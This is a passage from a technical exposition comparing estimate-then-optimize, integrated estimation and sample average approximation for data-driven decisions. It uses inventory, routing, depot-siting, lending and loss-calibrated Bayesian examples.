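‖f(x) − f*(x)‖² ≤ κ · E‖f(X) − f*(X)‖².

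They call this assumption recovery. It means a function in the class that is nearly right on average cannot be badly wrong in a rare situation. In the two-road example, f_θ differs from the truth by the same amount θ at every x, so κ = 1. The assumption also holds for linear functions of bounded features, unless one feature is an exact linear combination of the others. It holds for decision trees of limited depth that split on a fixed grid if the features have a density bounded away from zero.

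ETO's bound is proportional to κ^(1+α), so with α = 1, raising κ from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by 100. For linear functions, κ can be large when two features are highly correlated, because their separate effects are then hard to estimate from the records. ETO may then need many more records before its faster rate gives it a lower bound than IEO's.

### What the lower bound proves

Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, because an upper bound alone cannot show that IEO is slow when its true regret might be smaller. Suppose an analyst knows only that some class of policies contains the best one. Then for any method that picks a policy from this class, there is a problem satisfying the margin condition on which the method's regret is at least of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

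The difficult problem consists of k situations. In each, the class allows either of two routes, whichever routes are chosen in the others. One situation is common, and its best route is obvious. The other k − 1 are rare, with a total probability of ζ^α. In each rare situation, the expected times of the two routes differ by about ζ, and a coin flip decides which route is faster.

Individual travel times vary by much more than ζ, so the driver needs about 1/ζ² records of a rare situation to learn which route is better. She has about nζ^α/(k − 1). When ζ^(2+α) = (k − 1)/n, these two numbers are equal and any method will get a substantial share of the rare situations wrong. The regret is then of order ζ^α · ζ = ((k − 1)/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

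This bound applies to ETO too. ETO can do better only in problems where F contains f* and recovery holds with a fixed κ. In the construction, the rare situations become rarer as n grows, and records of the common situation can't be used to learn about them. Recovery excludes such cases because it requires a function that fits well on average to fit in the rare situations too.

The theorem shows that no method using only the policy class can beat IEO's worst-case rate. The difficult problem changes with n, so IEO may learn much faster in a fixed problem where the prediction class is right. For example, its regret falls exponentially if there are only finitely many possible forecasts and no exact ties. In the two-road example, k is 1 and the bound is zero, so only the simulation and cube-root theory support the n^(−2/3) rate there.

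### If the prediction class is wrong

All the results in favour of ETO assume that F contains f*. The fast rate for IEO requires only that the best policy is among those that F induces, which can be true even if F predicts badly.

Suppose that in the two-road example the expected Y is 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative, but the analyst keeps the model x − θ. The best policy still switches roads at zero, so θ = 0 produces it. But the average of Y is now 1/4 instead of 0, and least squares moves θ to −1/4 to match it. Even with unlimited records, the ETO driver takes road B when x is between −1/4 and 0, for a regret of (1/4)²/2 = 1/32. Under IEO, θ still converges to zero.

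If the induced policies do not include the optimal policy, neither method can bring regret to zero. IEO still converges to the best policy in the class, whereas ETO may not. Hu and colleagues say this may be the main reason to prefer IEO, because a simple model can easily be wrong. They see the clearest need for IEO when people must be able to understand the model, as with a shallow decision tree. Such a tree is probably misspecified, but IEO at least finds the tree that gives the best decisions.

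They also explain why an analyst who doubts F might still use it to generate policies instead of choosing a class of policies directly. Using F is convenient because every policy it induces satisfies the constraints, so the driver always gets a connected route.

Another reason to prefer IEO is that costs may not be linear, as in the shop's ordering problem. ETO then has to estimate, for each x, either the whole distribution of Y or the expected cost of every possible decision. A policy still assigns only one decision to each x, so fitting it directly may be more practical.

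An analyst who doubts a model can also make it more flexible. If f* is β-smooth, ETO with local polynomials has the rate n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), the same as for plug-in classifiers. This result requires neither a parametric formula nor the recovery assumption. The rate is faster than the general rate for IEO only if αβ > d. With five features and α = 1, f* would need, roughly, more than five derivatives. ETO's advantage with parametric models therefore does not automatically carry over to flexible ones.

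Both methods, as described so far, need the travel time of every road on every recorded day, including roads that nobody drove. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, study records that contain only the total time of the route taken. IEO then has to estimate how long other routes would have taken, for example by first fitting a prediction model by least squares. They suggest that this model can be more flexible than the one that induces the policies. They also extend the fast-rate analysis of IEO to policy classes that do not contain the best policy, adding terms for misspecification and for errors in the estimated travel times. The past routes must be varied enough to estimate the travel times of the alternatives, and the choice of route must not have depended on anything unrecorded that also affected travel times.

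## Smooth decisions: why maximum likelihood wins when the model is right

In the linear problems that Hu and colleagues study, ETO's advantage over IEO can grow with the data because ETO's regret shrinks faster. The shop's ordering problem is different because its expected cost curves smoothly around the best order. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) show that in such problems ETO, IEO and SAA all have regret of order 1/n if the model is right. ETO's regret is still the smallest, but only by a constant factor.

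The rates are the same because a small change in the decision changes the recorded cost only slightly. If the shop raises its order by one unit, the cost of any recorded day changes by at most 19, without the jumps of the two-road example. The cost of a single day has a kink where the order equals demand, but the theorem allows kinks. It requires the expected cost V to have a positive second derivative at the best order w*.

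### Regret as a squared error

Near w*, a Taylor expansion of the expected cost gives

V(w) ≈ V(w*) + V′(w*)(w − w*) + ½ V″(w*)(w − w*)².

The middle term is zero because w* minimizes V, so

R(w) ≈ ½ V″(w*)(w − w*)².

All three methods produce decisions that differ from w* by an error of order n^(−1/2), which is approximately normal in large samples. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of this error, so it is of order 1/n. To rank the methods, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiply the regret by n and compare the limiting distributions.

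Suppose demand in the shop is truly exponential with mean 50. The best order is 50 · ln 20, about 150, and the lowest expected cost is also about 150 a day. V″(w*) is 20 times the density of demand at w*, which comes to 1/50. Regret is therefore about (w − w*)²/100, and an order 10 units off costs the shop about 1 extra a day.

Under ETO the order is the average recorded demand times ln 20. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so the average has variance 50²/n and the order has variance

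(ln 20)² · 50²/n = 8.97 · 50²/n.

Under IEO and SAA the order is the 95th percentile of the records. In large samples the q-th quantile of n records has variance q(1 − q)/(n f²), where f is the density at the true quantile. Here f is 0.05/50, so the variance is

0.95 · 0.05 · 50²/(0.05² · n) = 19 · 50²/n.

Dividing both variances by 100 gives expected regrets of about 224/n for ETO and 475/n for IEO and SAA. With 100 records, that is 2.2 a day for ETO and 4.8 for the other two. IEO needs about 2.1 times as many records as ETO to reach the same expected regret, however low that target is.

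The whole distribution of regret is also better under ETO. In the limit, n times the regret is distributed as 224 times the square of a standard normal variable for ETO and 475 times that square for IEO. With 100 records, the chance of a regret above 5 is about 14% under ETO and 30% under IEO, and the chance of a regret above 10 is about 3% and 15%. ETO therefore stochastically dominates IEO, but in this example the IEO order is still closer to w* on about one set of records in three.

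### Where the Cramér-Rao bound comes in

The Cramér-Rao bound is a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a parameter from data. It depends on the score, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood of one observation with respect to θ. For exponential demand the score is

s(z) = (z − θ)/θ².

The derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ has variance I, the Fisher information, which here is 1/θ². No unbiased estimator of θ has a variance below 1/(nI). In large samples, the same limit holds for every regular estimator, meaning one whose behaviour does not change abruptly when the true θ changes very slightly. Maximum likelihood reaches this limit in large samples.

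This already suggests that ETO should win, since IEO is just another way of estimating θ. In their proof, Elmachtoub and colleagues apply the bound to the slope of the cost at the best order. For the shop, this slope is

g(z) = 1 if z is below w*, and −19 if z is above it.

The slope g has mean zero under the true distribution, and IEO and SAA choose the order at which the average slope over the records is zero. The more the slope varies from day to day, the less accurate that order is. The variance of g is 0.95 · 1² + 0.05 · 19² = 19, which is the source of the 19 in the variance of the order.

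If the mean of demand were θ instead of 50, the expected slope at w* would be

m(θ) = 1 − 20 · e^(−w*/θ).

The derivative of m at the true θ equals the covariance of g and s. A squared covariance is never larger than the product of the two variances, so

Var(g) ≥ m′(θ)²/I.

With the shop's numbers, m′(50) is −(ln 20)/50 and I is 1/50², so the inequality becomes 19 ≥ 8.97. The left side is the variance of the IEO order and the right side is the variance of the ETO order, both in units of 50²/n.

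The two sides are equal only if the slope is a constant multiple of the score. With a squared-error cost and normal demand of known variance, both are proportional to the difference between demand and its mean, so ETO and IEO both order the average recorded demand. In the shop, the score depends on how high demand was, while the slope depends only on whether demand was above w*. The squared correlation between the score and the slope is 8.97/19, or 0.47.

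IEO's disadvantage depends on the cost of a missing unit. In the table, demand is still exponential, each leftover unit still costs 1, and variances are in units of θ²/n.

| Cost of a missing unit | Percentile to order | Variance under ETO | Variance under IEO | IEO records per ETO record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0.48 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 80th | 2.59 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 19 | 95th | 8.97 | 19 | 2.1 |
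| 99 | 99th | 21.2 | 99 | 4.7 |

ETO has the largest advantage when the order depends on rare days, which is also when it relies most on the exponential formula being right.

### From two methods to three

To separate IEO from SAA, we need several decisions that share parameters. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of V at w*, G for the covariance matrix of the slopes of the cost there, and J for the matrix of derivatives of the model's best decision with respect to θ. The large-sample covariances, all divided by n, are:

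| Method | Estimated quantity | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | θ | I⁻¹ |
| IEO | θ | (JᵀHJ)⁻¹ JᵀGJ (JᵀHJ)⁻¹ |
| SAA | w | H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ |

A covariance matrix is smaller than another if every weighted sum of the components has no higher variance. The matrix form of the Cramér-Rao bound implies that ETO's covariance is smaller than IEO's in this sense. In the limit, n times the regret is a weighted sum of independent squared standard normal variables. ETO's smaller covariance makes these weights no larger, so this limit is no more likely to exceed any given level under ETO than under IEO, which is the definition of stochastic dominance.

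Comparing IEO with SAA takes a geometric argument rather than the bound, because neither method uses the likelihood. If the model is right, w* is among the decisions that the model can induce. IEO considers only those decisions, so it can err only in the directions in which changing θ moves the decision, whereas SAA can err in every direction. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this restriction never increases the covariance. When the model is right, the order from best to worst is therefore ETO, IEO, SAA, the reverse of the order they find when the model is wrong.

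One of their experiments shows how much each step reduces regret. A shop sells five products, and demand for product j is normal with mean 3j and standard deviation 1. A missing unit costs 5 and a leftover unit costs 1. The model gives product j a mean of jθ, where θ is the only unknown parameter and has a true value of 3. The covariances above imply an expected regret of about 0.75/n for ETO, 1.67/n for IEO and 8.3/n for SAA. SAA makes five separate errors, each with an expected regret of 1.67/n, while IEO makes only one. In this example, using the model to link the products reduces regret by a factor of 5, and fitting the model by likelihood instead of by cost reduces regret by a further factor of 2.2.

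### Capacity limits and forecasts

Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the ranking to decisions under known constraints, such as a limit on storage. They assume that the cost and the constraints are convex, that the binding constraints do not duplicate each other, and that the multipliers measuring how strongly the constraints bind change smoothly with θ. The proof is harder because a constraint also reduces SAA's errors, so it is not enough to show that IEO beats unconstrained SAA. For instance, if the total order is fixed, SAA can no longer get the total wrong.

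In their constrained experiment, the five orders can total at most 40. Without the limit, the best orders would total about 50, so the limit binds. Since all five products have the same costs and the same spread of demand, the model's best order for product j becomes 8 + (j − 3)θ. These orders total 40 for every θ, so θ only determines how the shop divides that total among the products.

The 40-unit limit helps ETO far more than IEO. An error in θ now raises the cost less, and ETO still learns θ from the demand for every product, including its overall level. Its expected regret falls from 0.75/n to about 0.13/n. IEO can learn θ only by comparing what different divisions of the 40 units would have cost. Its expected regret stays at about 1.66/n, and SAA's falls only to about 6.6/n. ETO therefore needs about a twelfth as many records as IEO to reach the same expected regret, compared with a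 little under half without the limit.

The ranking of ETO and IEO also holds in problems with context, where plain SAA is no longer part of the comparison. The proof applies the Cramér-Rao bound separately at each x, then uses a matrix version of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to average over the contexts. In the experiment, the shop sells one product and observes two features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Demand is normal with variance 1 and mean 2 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the shop must estimate all three coefficients. The formulas give an expected regret of about 2.2/n for ETO and 5.0/n for IEO.

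### The simulations

These figures are large-sample limits, so Elmachtoub and colleagues used simulations to test whether the ranking also holds with few records. For the five products, with and without the capacity limit, they used 10 to 50 records and repeated each simulation with 50 random seeds. They plot the median and quartiles of regret. In the well-specified case, ETO did best and SAA worst at every sample size. ETO also beat IEO in the simulations with features, which they say require more records.

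An experiment with two products and 500 simulations tested stochastic dominance directly. It estimated how often n times the regret exceeded 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the results matched the predicted order. The limiting chances of exceeding 1 are about 25% for ETO, 44% for IEO and 74% for SAA. ETO also had the lowest mean, second moment and third moment of regret, and SAA had the highest, even in small samples.

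In the portfolio experiment, the cost is 0.7 times the variance of the portfolio's return, minus the return. The assets are independent, and asset j has a normal return with mean 9 + 3j. The investor knows the spread of each return and estimates the means from 10 to 50 records. Over 100 random seeds, ETO again performed best, followed by IEO and then SAA.

In the newsvendor experiments, the paper's formula for the maximum likelihood estimate of θ divides total recorded demand by n(1 + 2 + … + 5). The true maximum likelihood estimate would give more weight to products with a larger j, because their demand responds more strongly to θ. If the simulations used the printed formula, ETO's limit for the five products without a capacity constraint would be about 0.92/n instead of 0.75/n. That is still well below IEO's 1.67/n, so the error would not explain ETO's lead.

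The simulated data come from the model that ETO fits. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the theorem's ranking appears with only 10 records, but they cannot show how often an analyst's model will be correct.

### Conditions behind the theorem

ETO's advantage is guaranteed only if it uses maximum likelihood or an equally efficient estimator. Suppose the shop with exponential demand estimated the mean by dividing the median of its records by ln 2, which is reasonable because the median of an exponential variable is its mean times ln 2. The order would then have a variance of 18.7 · 50²/n, only slightly lower than IEO's 19 · 50²/n.

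The theorem also assumes that there is a single best decision and that only one value of θ leads to it. Without context, this implies that the model has no more parameters than decisions. A shop with one product and normal demand violates this assumption if it knows neither the mean nor the standard deviation, because many pairs of values lead to the same order. ETO still does better there, with an order variance of about 2.35σ²/n at the shop's usual costs, compared with 4.47σ²/n for SAA, where σ is the standard deviation of demand. The theorem as stated does not cover this case, so these figures come from a separate calculation.

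The need for large samples is more serious. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a correct model may need many parameters, and with limited data their estimates may be so noisy that a small, wrong model gives better decisions. The theorem compares ways of fitting the same model, so it can't be used to choose between a larger model and a smaller one.

### The objection from operational statistics

Long before 2023, a group of operations researchers had argued that estimating first is a mistake even when the model is right. Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005), in *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, write that separating estimation from optimization leads to a suboptimal inventory policy. They instead propose an operational statistic, a function that maps the data directly to an order quantity. Feng and Shanthikumar (2023), in *The framework of parametric and nonparametric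 operational data analytics*, generalize this method. They first identify a suitable class of such functions, then choose among them based on the resulting decisions.

The shop with exponential demand shows why they have a point. Consider every rule that orders a times the average recorded demand. ETO uses a = ln 20, about 3.00. The expected cost of any such rule is

θ · [a − 1 + 20 · (1 + a/n)^(−n)],

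and the value of a that minimizes it is

a = n · (20^(1/(n+1)) − 1).

This value does not depend on θ, so the shop can calculate it without knowing the true mean. With 10 records, a is 3.13, and the resulting order has a lower expected cost than ETO's for every true mean. ETO is therefore not optimal in small samples, even with the correct model. The table shows the exact expected regret for a true mean of 50.

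| Records | ETO | Best multiple of the average | IEO and SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 4.82 |

The improvement over ETO is only about 2% with 10 records and less than 0.5% with 100. As n grows, a approaches ln 20 and the two rules converge. This fits the reply by Elmachtoub and colleagues, who say that operational statistics typically reduce to the traditional solution in large samples and that the small-sample gains depend on the structure of the particular problem. The structure here is that demand scales with θ, so a single a is best for every θ.

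The best multiple also has little in common with IEO as defined here. Like ETO, it uses the average of the records, and it relies on the exponential model to calculate the expected cost. IEO uses little of that information and does much worse than either. So the objection is a reason to account for estimation error when choosing the order, but not a reason to fit θ to the recorded costs.

Taking the error into account can mean ordering more or less. A higher multiple reduces the risk of ordering too little, which raises expected cost more steeply than ordering too much, but it also magnifies any error in the average. The first effect is stronger when a missing unit costs 19, so the best multiple goes up. The second is stronger when a missing unit costs 3, and with 10 records the best multiple falls from ln 4 (about 1.39) to 1.34.

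*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* has an example with a missing-unit cost of 3, a true mean of 50 and 10 records that average 44. ETO orders 61.04 units, which has a true expected cost of 70.03, compared with the lowest possible cost of 69.31. A Bayesian method that Hill proposed in 1997 and the best multiple both order 59.14 units, which costs 70.42. Correcting the order downward raises the cost here because the records' average is already too low, but the correction helps on average over all possible records.

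The rule matches Hill's order because averaging the cost over a suitable distribution for the unknown mean leads to the same rule. *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis* (Chu, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2008) uses Bayesian methods to find the optimal operational statistic for the newsvendor problem. *Solving the Price-Setting Newsvendor Problem with Parametric Operational Data Analytics (ODA)* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to a shop that also sets its price, where the model has to describe how demand responds to price.

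## Wrong models: the case for fitting to the decision

Maximum likelihood does best when the model is right because it estimates θ at least as precisely as any other method. If the model is wrong, no value of θ is true, and a precise estimate may lead to a bad order. Collecting more data then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the order.

### Where each method ends up

Let p(z) be the true density of demand and p(z; θ) the density under the model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

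KL(θ) = E[ log p(z) − log p(z; θ) ],

where the average is over true demand. It is zero if the two densities agree and positive otherwise. As records accumulate, the average log-likelihood that ETO maximizes approaches E[log p(z; θ)]. The other term, E[log p(z)], does not depend on θ, so the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood is also the one with the lowest KL divergence. ETO converges to this value, θ_KL. IEO minimizes the average recorded cost, which approaches V(w(θ)), so it converges to the best-in-class parameter θ*.

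With unlimited data, the regrets are therefore:

- ETO: V(w(θ_KL)) − V(w*)
- IEO: V(w(θ*)) − V(w*)
- SAA: 0

IEO's regret cannot be higher than ETO's, because θ* is by definition the parameter in the class whose decision has the lowest regret, and θ_KL belongs to the same class. The same argument holds if ETO replaces maximum likelihood with least squares or any other criterion that picks a parameter from that class.

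Elmachtoub and colleagues state this as a theorem. It reverses their ranking for correct models, putting SAA first, IEO second and ETO last. The theorem assumes that each method has a single limit, and it allows ties. If the limits differ, the gap stays the same size however much data the shop collects, instead of shrinking like 1/n.

ETO can lead to a worse decision because KL divergence doesn't account for costs. Liu returns to the driver with two roads and adds 5 to the second road's cost wherever that road is already the more expensive one. This is a large change in the distribution as measured by KL divergence, but the driver should still take the same road.

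### An exponential model of uniform demand

Suppose demand in the shop is uniform between 0 and 100, and the shop still models it as exponential. Leftover units cost 1 and missing units 19, as before. For an order w between 0 and 100, the expected cost is

V(w) = w²/200 + 19 · (100 − w)²/200.

The best order is 95, which costs 47.5 a day. Above 100, every further unit is certain to be left over, and V(w) = w − 50.

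Under ETO, the fitted mean converges to the true mean of 50. The shop orders 50 · ln 20 = 149.8 units, almost 50 more than the highest possible demand, and pays 99.8 a day. Its regret is 52.3, and more data does not reduce it.

IEO converges to the correct order of 95 by fitting a mean demand of 95/ln 20 = 31.7. That mean is wrong, and the fitted distribution describes demand worse than ETO's does, with a KL divergence of 0.43 instead of 0.31.

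IEO needs only four records here to have lower expected regret than ETO. With three records, ETO's expected regret is 69 and IEO's is 78. With four, IEO's falls to 49, which is already below ETO's limit. With 100, IEO's is about 0.6.

How much harm the wrong model does depends on the cost of a missing unit. The table gives the limits with unlimited data.

| Cost of a missing unit | Best order | Mean that IEO fits | ETO order | ETO regret |
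|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72.1 | 34.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 80 | 49.7 | 80.5 | 0.006 |
| 19 | 95 | 31.7 | 149.8 | 52.3 |
| 99 | 99 | 21.5 | 230.3 | 130.8 |

When a missing unit costs 4, ETO has almost no regret, because the exponential distribution with mean 50 happens to have nearly the same 80th percentile as the uniform one. The exponential formula is very inaccurate in the upper tail, which matters only when missing units are expensive.

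IEO has no regret in any row, but it needs a different mean each time. A mean fitted to one set of costs can lead to poor orders under another. If the shop fitted 31.7 and the cost of a missing unit then fell from 19 to 1, the old model would lead it to order 22 units, for a regret of 7.9. ETO's estimate of 50, the true mean, would give a regret of only 2.4. A shop that uses IEO has to refit whenever its costs change, and it should not use the fitted mean to plan anything else, such as staffing.

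Elmachtoub and colleagues also simulated wrong models. They gave false standard deviations to the shop with five products, both with and without the capacity limit, and to an investor choosing a portfolio. In each case SAA did best and ETO worst, even with 10 to 50 records. ETO also did worse than IEO when a shop with features assumed uniform demand and true demand was normal. Their theorem does not cover this last case, because normal demand sometimes falls outside any fixed range, so the KL divergence is infinite for every θ and ETO has no θ_KL to converge to.

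### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

A model can also fail because it predicts the wrong thing. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that ETO's decisions can be arbitrarily bad even when it predicts the expected value of each uncertain quantity perfectly.

Suppose a company must put a depot either in the city or beside the motorway. Its cost is the number of deliveries times the travel time for each. Half of all days are rainy, and rain increases orders and slows city traffic.

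| | Dry day | Rainy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Minutes from the city depot | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes from the motorway depot | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Total minutes, city depot | 1,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Total minutes, motorway depot | 2,200 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

ETO predicts 200 deliveries and 20 minutes, both of which are exactly right on average. It multiplies them to get 4,000 minutes for the city, compares this with 4,400 for the motorway, and chooses the city. But the city depot really takes 5,000 minutes. The average of a product is

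E[TD] = E[T] · E[D] + Cov(T, D),

and ETO has left out the covariance, which is 1,000 here. In effect, its model assumes that travel times and deliveries are independent, so it is misspecified even though every prediction is accurate.

If rain reduced deliveries from 300 to 100 instead, the city depot would take 3,000 minutes. ETO would still predict 4,000, but it would correctly choose the city. Cameron and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with 20 customers and 20 possible sites. ETO's disadvantage grew as the correlation became more positive. With negative correlation, it usually chose the right site despite badly overestimating the cost. Integrated training matched the best achievable result throughout. The formula they give for the simulated data would make demand and travel times uncorrelated, so the results presumably come from a different formula.

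The unbounded gap comes from a more extreme case, in which a van in each of d districts can take either a toll road that costs 0.2 or a street whose cost is demand times delay. On half the days demand is 1 and delay is 0, and on the other half it is the reverse, so the street never costs anything. ETO predicts the average of 1/2 for both quantities, which puts the street's estimated cost at 1/4, so the company chooses the toll road in every district. If the company also has a fixed cost of 1, it pays 1 + 0.2d when it could have paid 1, and the ratio grows without limit as d increases.

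Cameron and colleagues also prove that predicting averages is enough when the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, as in the earlier routing problems. It is also enough for a product of two quantities if they are independent given the features. The delivery company could therefore make ETO work by adding the weather as a feature. It could also predict the product directly, which is how Cameron and colleagues compute the benchmark in their simulation. So ETO can succeed if the analyst knows which quantity to predict, but IEO has the advantage that she does not need to know this in advance.

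IEO has a similar weakness if the model passes only one predicted value of each quantity to the optimizer, because some good decisions are compromises that are not optimal for any single prediction. For example, a hiker who packs as if either rain or sun were certain will never choose clothes that are tolerable in both.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Cameron and colleagues list published work on bus lines, ride-sharing and car supply chains that multiplies predictions without controlling for weather or season. They could not measure the losses because they could not get the raw data for any of this work.

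### Yes-or-no decisions

ETO predicts too little in the depot example, but when a decision has only two possible actions, it often estimates more than the decision requires. A lender who gains 1 from a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one should lend if the probability of repayment is above 4/5. Elliott and Lieli (2013) point out in *Predicting binary outcomes* that she only needs to know which applicants are above this cutoff, not each applicant's exact probability.

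This makes it easier to specify a model correctly for the decision than for the probability. If there is one feature and the probability crosses the cutoff three times, some cubic polynomial has the right sign everywhere, whatever the true curve looks like between the crossings. Elliott and Lieli choose its coefficients to maximize the average utility that the decisions would have earned on the records. This is IEO with gains in place of costs. Lieli and White apply the idea to German loan data. They argue that comparing a maximum likelihood estimate with a fixed cutoff, as lenders often do, can work against the lender's objective.

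In their 2010 working paper, Elliott and Lieli compare the two ways of fitting on simulated data. The first simulation has 75 records, and the true log-odds are a cubic function of one feature. The second has 500 records, two features and a more complicated curve, which no polynomial model of the log-odds matches, although a cubic can still reproduce its three crossings. The table shows utility on new data as a percentage of what a decision maker who knew the true probabilities would earn.

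| Simulation | Model | Fitted by likelihood | Fitted by utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, constant cutoff | cubic | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| First, constant cutoff | linear | 37.0 | 50.3 |
| First, sloping cutoff | cubic | 67.1 | 61.3 |
| First, sloping cutoff | linear | 11.6 | 31.9 |
| Second, equal stakes | cubic | 60.1 | 81.4 |
| Second, higher stakes near the centre | cubic | 34.2 | 71.9 |

Fitting by likelihood scores higher only in the two rows where its model of the probabilities is correct, by about 6 points. When that model is wrong, fitting by utility scores 13 to 38 points higher. In the last row, mistakes near the centre of the data count three times as much as elsewhere. Fitting by likelihood doesn't account for this, and its score drops by almost half compared with the row above.

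Using likelihood only when the model passes a test is risky, because the test can miss a wrong model. In the first simulation, a standard test detects that the linear model is wrong only about a third of the time. With a constant cutoff, an analyst who lets this test choose between the linear and cubic models earns 52.7% if she then fits by likelihood and 57.3% if she fits by utility. With a test based on utility, which rejects the linear model about twice as often, she earns 61.5%. In this example, fitting to the decision is the better choice if she cannot tell whether her model is right.

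The drawback of fitting by utility is overfitting. On the records used for fitting, the cubic model fitted by utility appears to earn 226% of what the true probabilities would earn, compared with 139% for likelihood. Judging the model by the 226% figure would be badly misleading. *Model selection in utility-maximizing binary prediction* (Su, 2021) proposes a penalized version of the method to reduce overfitting.

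### When the best in class is bad

IEO's guarantee is only relative to other members of the same class, all of which may be poor. In the five-product experiment of Elmachtoub and colleagues, for example, mean demand for product j is jθ. All five standard deviations are 1, but the shop now believes they are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. ETO correctly estimates θ = 3, so it gets every mean right, but it orders far too much of the first four products.

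IEO compensates by lowering θ to about 2.85. This reduces the order for product 5 five times as much as the order for product 1, so IEO orders too little of product 5 and still far too much of product 1. With these settings and unlimited data, regret on top of the unavoidable cost of 7.5 is about 7.6 for ETO and 6.8 for IEO, so fitting to the decision removes only about a tenth of the regret.

This seriously limits what IEO can do, but it is no reason to prefer ETO, because the shortcomings of the class raise costs under both methods and may raise them more under ETO. The remedy is a better class. To check whether it needs one, the shop can set some days aside and compare what the IEO and SAA orders would have cost on them. Here it would find about 14.3 a day for IEO and, with enough records, close to 7.5 for SAA.

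### Why keep a wrong model at all?

Because the model is wrong and SAA ranks first in that comparison, the shop should drop the model for these five products and learn its orders directly from the costs. But a wrong model can still be useful, because IEO uses it only to generate candidate decisions.

A demand model can help the shop use context, such as a weather forecast. SAA does not extend directly to this case, so the shop would have to choose a class of ordering rules, and that class can be wrong too. If the best order jumps on hot days, no rule that is linear in temperature will capture it. An owner may also find it easier to judge assumptions about demand than assumptions about orders. She may know that rain keeps about a third of her customers at home without knowing how it changes the 95th percentile of demand. A demand model turns what she knows into an ordering rule. Liu notes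 that neural networks trained to output decisions directly have done well in practice, but theoretical guarantees depend heavily on how the training loss relates to the cost of the decision.

Constraints are another reason to use a model. Suppose the five orders may total at most 40 and the shop makes each order a linear function of the temperature. The orders may stay within the limit on every recorded day and exceed it on the first unusually hot one. To cut them sensibly, the shop must know which shortages would cost it the most. It then has to solve an optimization problem based on expected demand, as IEO does. Elmachtoub and colleagues likewise write that guaranteeing feasible decisions leads back to methods like IEO. A model avoids this problem because the optimization step considers only decisions that satisfy the constraints.

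Finally, a model lets decisions share data. If the shop had assumed a standard deviation of 1.2 for all five products when the true value is 1, the model would still be wrong, but IEO's limiting regret would be only about 0.03. SAA would eventually do better because its regret goes to zero, but at the previous section's rates of 8.3/n for SAA and about 1.67/n for IEO, it would need roughly 260 records to catch up.

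## Bayesian inference fitted to the loss

ETO and IEO each fit a single value of θ. A Bayesian analyst instead gives every value a probability. She starts from a prior π(θ), which expresses what she believes before seeing the records D, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the records to get the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) · p(z₁; θ) · … · p(zₙ; θ).

She then takes the action with the lowest expected loss, averaged over the posterior. The loss enters only at this last step.

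Suppose the shop has exponential demand, a prior density proportional to 1/θ² and ten records that average 100. Averaged over the posterior, the chance that tomorrow's demand exceeds w is (1 + w/1000)^(−11). If a missing unit costs 19, the best order is 313 units, which demand exceeds with probability 1/20. If a missing unit costs 3, the best order is 134 units, which demand exceeds with probability 1/4. The shop computes the posterior once and uses it for both orders.

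If the likelihood is correct, the posterior is exact, and θ varies as the prior describes, no method has a lower expected loss on average than choosing the decision that minimizes posterior expected loss, so fitting to the loss cannot help. If the posterior is approximate or the likelihood is wrong, the loss may have to be used during inference as well, but the two problems need different remedies.

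### Approximating the posterior

For most models of practical interest, computing the exact posterior would take an impossible integral over all the parameters. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member q of a simple family, such as the normal distributions. It usually measures closeness by

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) ],

which does not depend on the loss. This divergence is large if q puts weight where the posterior has almost none, but it can be small if q merely leaves out a minor part of the posterior.

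Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argue that a minor part of the posterior may be the part that matters for the decision. In their example, the operator of a nuclear power plant has to infer the plant's temperature from measurements. Shutting the plant down has a moderate cost, but running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical temperature.

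Suppose, for example, that the temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 300 degrees with probability 0.9 and mean 400 degrees with probability 0.1, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees in both cases. The critical temperature is 390 degrees. A meltdown costs 100 and a shutdown costs 1, so the operator should shut the plant down if the chance of a meltdown is above 1%.

| Distribution | Chance of a meltdown | Action |
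|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 8.4% | shut down |
| Normal with the lowest KL(q‖p): mean 300, s.d. 10 | almost 0 | keep running |
| Normal with the posterior's mean and variance: mean 310, s.d. 31.6 | 0.6% | keep running |
| Normal with mean 310, s.d. 40 | 2.3% | shut down |

The normal distribution in the last row is not especially close to the posterior, but it leads to the right action. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose judging q by how much the expected loss of the action it leads to exceeds that of the best action, with both expectations taken under the exact posterior. This is regret with the posterior in place of the truth. Infinitely many normal distributions have zero regret in this sense for the plant, because they all lead to a shutdown.

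### A bound that includes the utility

Nobody can minimize this regret directly without the exact posterior, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues work with a bound. They turn the loss L into a utility u(θ, h) = M − L(θ, h) for each action h, where M is larger than any possible loss. The expected utility of h is

G(h) = ∫ p(θ | D) · u(θ, h) dθ.

Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral makes G an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

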